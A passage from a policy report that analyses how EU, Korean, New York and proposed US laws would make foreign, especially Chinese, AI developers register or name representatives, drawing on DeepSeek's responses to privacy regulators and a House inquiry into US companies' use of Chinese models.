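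The threat of delisting worked because it targeted Chinese companies that the Chinese government wanted to protect. A duty on American businesses to use only registered models, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would fall first on the cloud firm in Virginia and the software company in Denver. They might press Beihu to register or switch to another model. Neither response would put much pressure on the Chinese government unless many American customers were paying Beihu directly.

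The FDA can also hold drug shipments at the border, but someone in Ohio can download Beihu's model without a customs entry. China may soon have something closer to a customs check. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said the controls would cover transferring a model or deploying it on servers abroad, but not access through an API or an app. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had reportedly completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Beijing may therefore end up with a better list of the Chinese weights going abroad than Washington has.

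### Inspecting a model's training

Beihu could not decide on its own to admit American inspectors. Article 177 covers only securities business, and the audit agreement has no provisions on AI. Article 36 would clearly apply if an American court or prosecutor asked for Beihu's training records. It is less clear whether an AI registry in the Commerce Department would count as law enforcement, but Beihu's lawyers would probably tell it to ask for permission first.

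China has since given itself more ways to object. In April 2026 its cabinet issued two decrees within a week. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) describes them as largely consolidating and expanding tools developed since 2020. One restricts supply-chain investigations inside China. The other lets the government counter foreign laws that it considers an improper reach into China, including any that harm what Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) calls its "sovereignty, security and development interests". Beijing could apply that description to a law requiring Beihu to open its training records, but whether it does so is a political choice, as it was with the audit papers.

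Chinese companies can also decline to talk. In July 2026 a delegation from a commission that advises the US Congress on China visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. Wang Su (2026) reported this in *The Uninvited Inspectors* for a Chinese state outlet. The commission had no inspection powers and had urged tighter export controls the year before, so the refusals are weak evidence of how the companies would treat a regulator that controlled their access to a market.

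Even if Beijing consented and the inspectors reached Hangzhou, they would have no agreed way to inspect a model's training. Audit inspectors can compare an auditor's files with published standards, and drug inspectors have detailed rules on how a factory must make and test its products. Inspectors at Beihu could perhaps compare chip logs and electricity bills with the computing power the company had declared, and look for signs of distillation in the training data. But they would have no accepted list of records to demand, or rule for deciding whether the training had been safe enough.

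Inspectors would also be short of time. The first audit inspections took nine weeks, far longer than the eleven days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. A drug factory may make the same tablet for years, so an inspection report stays useful for a while, but Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 in about three months. An inspection of Beihu would have to focus on things that change more slowly than its models, such as its security, record-keeping and how it decides what to release, and leave the abilities of each new model to outside testers.

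## AI laws that make foreign developers register or name a representative

The European Union and South Korea already require some foreign AI developers to name a local representative, as American law requires of foreign drug factories. New York will require the largest developers to register starting January 1, 2027. Unlike the foreign-agent laws, these laws apply directly to a company like Beihu, whether or not it hires a lobbyist or has ties to the Chinese state. Each law covers only developers above some threshold, and the thresholds differ so much that the same company can be covered in the EU and South Korea but not in New York.

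### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based. Its preamble lists APIs and direct downloads as ways of doing so. The Act would therefore cover Beihu if it sold API access in Paris or published weights that people there could download.

Developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. They must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, the computing power and energy used in training, and the origin of the training data. McKernon and colleagues proposed a similar list for their model registry but wanted developers to file it before release.

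The Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so an honest notification could arrive before the model is finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or its number of European business users.

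A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it releases a model. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the law must resign and tell the office why. A Beihu representative in Dublin would therefore hold documents that EU officials could demand without going to Hangzhou, although Beihu would have written them.

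If Beihu publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with basic information about the model, it needs neither a representative nor the technical documentation. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. For Chinese developers that publish their weights, whether these requirements apply therefore depends almost entirely on whether a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations.

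A company in Munich that builds Beihu's model into its software doesn't normally take over Beihu's duties. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 set out two main exceptions. A company that alters a model becomes the developer of the altered version if the extra training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few companies would do. If Beihu clearly excludes the EU from its licence, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market counts as the model's developer. The Munich company would then have to provide documents about a training run in Hangzhou that it knows little about.

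Tencent, another Chinese developer, excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for several of its Hunyuan models. A developer that does this doesn't have to notify anyone, and European companies can't lawfully use the model, so they have to find another one.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Moonshot's Kimi K2 but not Kimi K3. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal kept the duties to notify and to appoint a representative.

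A search in early December 2026 found no public record that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had notified the Commission of a model or appointed a representative under the Act. This is weak evidence that they haven't, because the search was not exhaustive and a company can do both without announcing it. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Developers can also sign a code of practice to show how they will comply. The signatories the Commission named in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but no Chinese company. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a company is ignoring the law.

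### South Korea's domestic agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers AI systems outside the country if they affect users or markets inside it, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. A foreign AI company without an office there must appoint a domestic agent if it meets any one of these thresholds, which the International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, converts into dollars:

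- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need an agent if the science ministry has fined it for ignoring an order to suspend or correct something.

The agent's work is narrower than in the EU. According to the legal guides publisher Chambers, the agent submits safety results for systems above a computing threshold, applies for rulings on whether a system is "high-impact", and supports the safety measures for such systems. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and developers whose systems exceed it may have to manage risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the ministry. If the agent breaks the rules, the law treats the violation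 as the foreign company's own.

The penalties are small. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, or about $20,000, and for high-impact systems the ministry can impose it only after a company has ignored a formal order. Officials also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. When the ministry set out its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as the obvious candidates to appoint an agent.

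South Korea's thresholds have drawn opposite complaints. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, argues that they exempt all but the largest technology companies. This seems right for the thresholds on total revenue and daily users, but the $6.6 million threshold for AI revenue is low, and many start-ups would exceed it if it counts worldwide sales.

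ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually opposes heavy technology regulation, wants to drop the revenue and user thresholds. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes stricter oversight only for high-impact systems, whether the company is foreign or Korean. That would be fairer to foreign companies. But officials need an agent they can call about a company they can't visit, and they may need to call before they know whether its system is high-impact.

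The law would apply to Beihu mainly because of its app and API, which bring in users and revenue that officials can count. Free downloads bring in neither, so if Beihu gave away its weights and earned little elsewhere, a thousand Korean companies could run its model without Beihu having to appoint an agent.

### New York, California and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that these changes brought the law closer to California's, which has been in force since January 2026.

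The law applies only to models that were trained using more than 10²⁶ operations and are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", according to IRMI, an insurance-education publisher. It applies wherever the developer is based. All developers of such models must publish a report on each one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. "Large frontier developers" must also publish a framework for managing risks and follow it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer counts as large if its revenue, together with that of companies under common control, exceeds $500 million a year.

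Only large developers have to register. They file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which had opened registration by November 2026, according to *New York RAISE Act* by the trade publication The Paypers. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Information about the models comes from the published reports, which describe each model's intended uses and, for large developers, the results of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

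California requires the same frameworks and reports as New York (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*) but has no comparable register. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

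None of the three states appears to require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative. If Beihu were large enough and students in Buffalo used its app, it would have to register in New York. If it failed to register, the state could sue but would have trouble serving the papers and collecting the fine. The cloud firm in Virginia could go on selling New Yorkers access to the model, because the law doesn't require customers or hosts to check that a developer has registered.

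The Department of Financial Services also supervises banks and insurers, including any New York insurers that use the Denver company's claims software, and could ask them which models they rely on. It would learn more about the use of Beihu's model in the state from their answers than from Beihu's disclosure statement.

### Which Chinese developers the laws cover

Chinese developers rarely publish the computing power behind their newest models. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The companies' own technical reports on models released between December 2024 and July 2025 give these results:

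| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

All four models fall below both thresholds. The EU's threshold is two to three and a half times their estimated training compute, and the American threshold is more than twenty times their estimated compute. The laws also count the reinforcement learning done after the main training run, most of which the estimates leave out.

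The models of 2026 are larger. If about the same share of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is active as in Kimi K2, it uses about 90 billion parameters for each token. It would pass the EU's threshold after about 19 trillion training tokens, a little more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations after about 185 trillion. So Kimi K3 is probably above the European threshold and, unless Moonshot used an enormous amount of compute for reinforcement learning, below the American one.

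Revenue is easier to judge for the two publicly traded companies. Alibaba took in 996 billion yuan, or about $137 billion, in the year to March 2025. Zhipu reported 312 million yuan for 2024, or about $43 million, in the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing.

DeepSeek publishes no accounts. In March 2025 it calculated that one day's use of its models would have earned $562,027 at full price, though it said its real revenue was much lower. South Korea's threshold for AI revenue is about 3% of what DeepSeek would earn in a year at that rate. DeepSeek's founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose income would probably count towards New York's $500 million threshold. Moonshot is private too. Alibaba held about 36% of it in 2024, which is probably too little to make Alibaba's revenue count as Moonshot's.

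On these figures, the laws would probably apply as follows:

| Developer | Must notify the EU? | Must appoint a Korean agent? | Must register in New York? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Probably, if its models have grown as Moonshot's have | Over the revenue threshold, but its Korean operations may count as an office | Large enough, but only if a model passes 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek | Probably, on the same assumption | Probably | Probably not, because of computing power |
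| Moonshot | Probably, for Kimi K3 | Probably | Probably not |
| Zhipu | Probably, on the same assumption | Yes, unless it has an office there | No, unless its revenue has grown more than tenfold |

The Korean column assumes that the AI revenue test counts worldwide sales. If it counts only sales in South Korea, Moonshot and Zhipu might not have to name a representative. DeepSeek had already named a Korean representative in 2025, during a privacy dispute.

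New York's register will therefore probably open without the Chinese developers whose models American companies download most readily. Computing power is a poor proxy for capability here. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot was about three months behind the best American models in December 2026, and it seems to have used much less computing power than New York's threshold. The EU's lower threshold covers more of these models, but a company that trains efficiently could fall below it too. The EU can still designate such a model for its capabilities, whereas New York's definition depends on computing power alone.

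### The 2024 federal proposal

The US government came close to a national reporting rule two years earlier. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), once a company gave notice, the bureau would send it questions about its training plans, its security, its safety test results and who held the model weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

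The rule applied only to a "covered US person", meaning an American citizen or permanent resident, an organisation formed under American law, or an individual in the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of Beihu would have had to report its own training runs, but not Beihu's runs in Hangzhou.

This limit followed from the rule's purpose. The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey the industries that supply its armed forces. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) presented it as an extension of the bureau's long-standing surveys of defence suppliers. A developer in Hangzhou isn't part of the American defence industry, and the bureau could not have made it answer. The executive order behind the rule dealt with foreign developers separately, through a plan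 to make American cloud firms report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. His administration turned to removing regulation it considered burdensome, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts, while the states kept passing their own laws.

### The 2026 bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which six members of the House introduced in July 2026, contains a register much like New York's. Under the July text in the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would give:

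- the company's names, its main address and any offices in the United States
- for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years
- for a listed company, only owners of at least 50%
- three contacts, one of them responsible for answering questions about the law

The developer would pay a fee, renew the statement every year and update it after any material change. The Commerce Department would publish the list of registered companies.

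The ownership questions would be useful to Australian officials when a developer is foreign. If Beihu were private, its statement would show Hangzhou's 16% stake, which officials would otherwise have to trace themselves. The stake would not appear if Beihu were listed on a stock exchange, as Zhipu is.

The July bill doesn't exempt foreign developers, but it has no provisions specific to them. It doesn't require them to name an authorised representative, and they must list American offices in their statement only if they have any. A developer that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year, which is roughly 1% of what a company must spend on AI each year to count as large. Alibaba and probably Zhipu have spent enough to meet the bill's test of $1 billion over three years, and both have earned more than $50 million. But like New York's law, the bill applies only to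 developers that have passed 10²⁶ operations.

The same difficulty is clearer in the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's release or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The order would take effect when the government served it on the developer. Because Beihu has no American office or agent, the order might have to go through the Chinese government under an international treaty, which can take months, while the first, provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most.

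Serving the order would not recall the weights. The bill tries to deal with copies by applying an order to derivative models, including fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and to later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. That might include a Virginia cloud firm under contract to Beihu, but probably not the Denver company if it had downloaded the weights and altered them on its own. The order could therefore cover the Denver company's version of the model without binding the company.

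The bill would do more when a model is released. Any developer above 10²⁶ operations, however small its revenue, would have to publish a report when it released a new model, and the bill treats releasing the weights as a change that can require another report. If Kimi K3 had passed the threshold, Moonshot might have had to publish one report when it opened access and another when it published the weights eleven days later. The bill would make knowingly false statements illegal. American customers could read the reports and might refuse to buy from a developer that published none, and that refusal would put more pressure on Beihu than the fine.

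Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The July version would have barred states from imposing their own transparency rules on AI developers, and would probably have blocked New York's register too. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, would require approval before an advanced model is released, with outside organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. Its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, calls the plan "a floor – not a ceiling" that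 leaves states free to adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions foreign developers. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators could work inside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, but they would need the Chinese government's consent to work inside Beihu's. The effect of requiring approval before release would depend on whose release the requirement covered. If it covered only the developer's, Beihu could still publish weights from Hangzhou in violation of American law. If it also stopped American hosts and software companies from offering an unapproved model, it would keep the model out of most American products, but people who had downloaded the model could still run it.

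In September, Senate leaders were working on a separate bill that would also let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would apply to the most capable models, and that the US companies with such models were Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The bill could exclude Chinese developers while they remained a few months behind, depending on where it set the capability threshold.

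Another draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, has the same weakness for small companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that it would cover only developers with revenue above $50 million, while the state laws apply some duties to smaller ones. But one provision doesn't depend on a foreign developer's cooperation. The draft would establish the Commerce Department's AI testing institute, CAISI, in law and have it assess competitors' AI systems as well as American ones, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISI had already helped test Kimi K3 in July without such a law.

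## How DeepSeek answered regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany

DeepSeek, like the fictional Beihu, has its headquarters in Hangzhou. Its dealings with foreign regulators are the closest thing to a test of how Beihu might behave. In January 2025 its free chatbot app reached the top of the American App Store, and within days privacy regulators in Europe and Asia wrote to the company. They asked about personal data rather than the dangers of its models, but some of their questions would also suit a register, such as who is responsible for the service locally and what data the model was trained on.

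Like the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires non-EU companies that serve people in the EU to appoint a representative there. DeepSeek launched without one, and it had none in South Korea either.

### Italy

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies that run DeepSeek. According to *IA*, its press notice from that day, the Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, where they got it, what they used it for, their legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, reports that the Garante also asked what information the companies used to train the model and whether that included personal data scraped from the web.

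The companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

The Garante found that the app had been removed from Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy and had to obey the GDPR. It ordered the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy (*Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025). It listed violations including an English-only privacy policy, the failure to answer its main questions, and the lack of a representative. The Garante did establish that DeepSeek stored users' data in China, but it learned this from the published privacy policy.

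The block was still in force a year later, according to Christakis and Raj, but DeepSeek seems to have kept its Italian users. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened a case against the same two companies for failing to warn users that the chatbot could make things up. Until then DeepSeek had told users only that they were dealing with an AI and that its replies were "for reference only", according to the legal news site Mondaq.

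This time the companies negotiated. They offered commitments, and in December 2025 the AGCM made these binding and closed the case. One commitment requires a permanent banner in Italian below the chat box, telling users to check the answers. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the commitments, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. The AGCM also closed similar cases against the French developer Mistral and a chatbot service called Nova AI, and found no infringement in any of the three. It announced the three outcomes together on April 30, 2026, and imposed no fines, PPC Land (2026) reported.

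The two Italian decisions are awkward to reconcile. The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to process Italian users' data, but the AGCM was deciding how DeepSeek should warn those same users with a banner in Italian, which makes sense only if Italians use the service.

### South Korea

DeepSeek launched in South Korea on January 15, 2025, with a privacy policy in Chinese and English. On January 31 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, emailed questions to DeepSeek's headquarters because the company had no Korean representative to contact. The PIPC also sought DeepSeek's cooperation through diplomatic channels, The Asia Business Daily reported. Meanwhile, PIPC staff analysed the service and found problems with how it communicated with third parties.

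DeepSeek named a domestic agent in South Korea on February 10 and admitted it had partly neglected Korean law when it launched worldwide, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. On February 15 it suspended new downloads on the PIPC's advice. Existing users could keep using the app and the website stayed open, so the PIPC could only urge caution, The Korea Times (2025) reported.

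The PIPC then inspected the service, and DeepSeek gave it documents on overseas transfers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The results, which the PIPC published on April 24, went well beyond anything the Garante had obtained:

- DeepSeek had sent personal data to four companies in China and the United States without users' consent and without disclosing the transfers. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) puts the number of Korean users at 1.5 million.
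- One of the four, a cloud firm affiliated with TikTok's owner ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used the firm for security and to improve the interface. The PIPC saw no need to send the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped doing so on April 10.
- DeepSeek trained its models on users' prompts as well as public data. Users had no way to refuse until March 17, during the inspection.
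- The service did not check users' ages, although its terms barred children under 14.
- The privacy policy covered the collection of keystroke patterns. DeepSeek said it had drafted that passage before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data.

The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had passed on, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, keep a full privacy policy available in Korean, and appoint a domestic representative. DeepSeek had already named an agent in February, so the PIPC presumably wanted a more formal arrangement. According to The Asia Business Daily, if a company accepts such correction recommendations within ten days, they have the force of an order, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days.

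DeepSeek's app returned to the stores on April 28, about ten weeks after the suspension. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the recommendations, but *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, in The Asia Business Daily, says the company accepted them only in part.

The PIPC kept checking, and in September 2026 it told DeepSeek and four other companies to improve their handling of privacy requests. DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). OpenAI's and Nike's domestic agents had handled complaints poorly, and Wrtn, a Korean AI company, had not replied. A government that requires foreign developers to name a representative would have to test periodically whether the representative answers.

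### Germany

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to take its apps out of the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp said the company had given her office no "convincing evidence" that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU.

Berlin's data protection commissioner did not try to fine DeepSeek because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to Matussek's *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*. Instead, on June 27, she reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, in coordination with three other German states (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). The EU's Digital Services Act lets people report illegal content to a platform, which must then review the report and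 decide what to do.

Such a report is not an order, and Apple and Google left the app in their German stores, where it was still available in January 2026.

Apple and Google may have had a legal reason not to remove the app. Christakis and Raj doubt that the rule Kamp relied on applies to DeepSeek. It covers "transfers" of data out of the EU, and the EU's privacy regulators have said in joint guidelines that a foreign company makes no transfer when it collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek might still be breaking other parts of the GDPR, but Apple and Google would have had to decide a question on which lawyers disagree. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* also warns that non-binding notices could leave the same app illegal in one EU country and legal in another.

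The app left the stores only in Italy and South Korea, where DeepSeek itself withdrew it. A register might make app stores more useful to regulators, because if the law barred unregistered developers from the stores, Apple and Google would only have to check the register. But this would mainly stop new downloads, since the website and installed apps kept working in both countries.

### Why DeepSeek answered some regulators

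DeepSeek cooperated with the Greek data protection authority while it was resisting the Berlin regulator. On May 21, 2025, the Greek authority ordered it to appoint a representative in the EU, and a week later DeepSeek reported that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna. The Garante had objected to the missing representative four months earlier, but only as one of many violations listed in its order.

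| Authority | What it wanted | What DeepSeek did | What the authority learned from DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italy, data protection | Answers about personal data and training | Withdrew the app and denied that the GDPR applied | Almost nothing |
| Italy, competition | Warnings about false answers | Agreed to binding commitments | How it would warn users |
| South Korea | Answers, then changes to the service | Named an agent, suspended downloads and supplied documents | Who received users' data and why, and that prompts went into training |
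| Greece | A representative in the EU | Appointed one within a week | The representative's name |
| Berlin | An end to unlawful transfers, or removal of the app | Did not comply | Nothing that convinced the commissioner |

Christakis and Raj offer three reasons for the better result in South Korea. The PIPC had a record of severe penalties, Korean law made foreign companies more accountable locally, and DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one.

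The PIPC's enforcement record may well have influenced DeepSeek's response. In 2024 it had fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won, and in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay it ordered the deletion of an AI model, the IAPP reports. The argument about local accountability is weaker, because DeepSeek named its local agent in February 2025, before South Korea tightened its rule on such agents in April. The market explanation has some direct support. The PIPC's chairman, Ko Hak-soo, said DeepSeek considered South Korea important, according to The Asia Business Daily, whereas the company told the Garante it had no plans to enter Italy.

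How much each demand required DeepSeek to change probably mattered at least as much. DeepSeek could hire a representative in Vienna, add a banner in Italian or stop sending prompts to one cloud firm, and still keep its servers in China. To satisfy the Berlin regulator and stay in the German app stores, it would have had to keep German data out of China or show that the Chinese authorities could not freely read it, which a company in Hangzhou can hardly do.

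Timing may also have affected how DeepSeek responded. The Garante issued its order two days after its first letter, while the PIPC spent almost three months on the case. Some of DeepSeek's silence may have been due to overload, since it reportedly had fewer than 200 employees at the time and regulators in more than a dozen countries were taking an interest in it.

If cost is the main explanation, a company like Beihu would probably give a register its name, address and a local contact if it valued the market even a little. It would be slower to hand over training records, particularly if it feared its own government's reaction. In September 2026, China's regulator was reported to be investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Lawyers at either company would have good reason to be nervous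 about sending more information abroad.

### What the regulators learned, and what they missed

South Korea learned the most because its officials examined the service themselves and then got documents from the company. They had noticed the third-party connections before DeepSeek admitted to any shortcomings, so they knew what to ask about. Berlin's regulator, by contrast, took its public description of the data DeepSeek collects from the company's website.

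The main published findings don't cover how much computing power DeepSeek used, what safety tests it ran or whether the Chinese government had a say in its releases, because the regulators were enforcing privacy and consumer law. DeepSeek's cooperation in Seoul is therefore only weak evidence of how it would answer these harder questions if an AI register required it to.

DeepSeek's model weights stayed available throughout. The Italian order applied to DeepSeek's own service, not to copies of its models on other people's machines, and the Korean suspension stopped only new downloads of the app. The computer scientist Stoyanovich told a US House committee that developers could get DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and the code-sharing site GitHub.

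This is mostly good news for a privacy regulator, because a company in Milan that runs the weights on its own servers need not send its customers' prompts to China. Ko called the use of open models "something to be encouraged", as long as officials watched for security problems. Luxembourg's regulator, however, advised people not to install the model files.

Downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release, according to US government figures cited by Christakis and Raj. The two conclude that regulators had no discernible effect on DeepSeek's growth worldwide, while its share of use in Europe and North America stayed low. The download figure is poor evidence about the Italian and Korean measures, because neither restricted downloads of the weights. The low share in the West is also hard to attribute to regulators, because users there had many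 other chatbots to choose from.

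## Downloaded models and products built on them

DeepSeek probably could not have told its regulators which companies were running its published weights. In 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives questioned American companies that used Chinese developers' models, instead of writing to the developers.

### The House investigation

On April 29, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They asked about the companies' use of Chinese models, their reasons for choosing them and any contact with the developers, as Jones reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026). In July they sent a similar request to DoorDash, according to the Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks*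 (2026).

All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also read internal records of how the companies had evaluated the models, received classified briefings, and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. They published a joint report on November 20. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

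| Company | Chinese models | Extent of use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, after engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six developers | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family |
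| Anysphere | A Moonshot base model | The basis of Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor |

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. So spending figures, which economists often use to measure how far a technology has spread, would miss both companies.

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". That may well be true, since a company that uses many models can still send 80,000 exchanges a day to one of them.

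The committees seem to have started with companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap", and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted the remark back to him in its letter. The letter to DoorDash cited a post on X by one of the company's founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Three such cases are not enough to estimate how many other companies use Chinese models without saying so. The committees call the three "illustrative, not exhaustive", as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes.

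To gauge wider use, the committees relied on download counts. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. Alibaba's models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because Airbnb needs only one copy of a model to serve all its guests, and a hobbyist may download ten models and never run them.

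The committees' chairmen compare the spread of Chinese models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks. Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove that equipment. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system, but could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Changing models doesn't require replacing physical equipment. Finding them is harder because, as the chairmen point out, anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product.

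### How Composer 2's base became public

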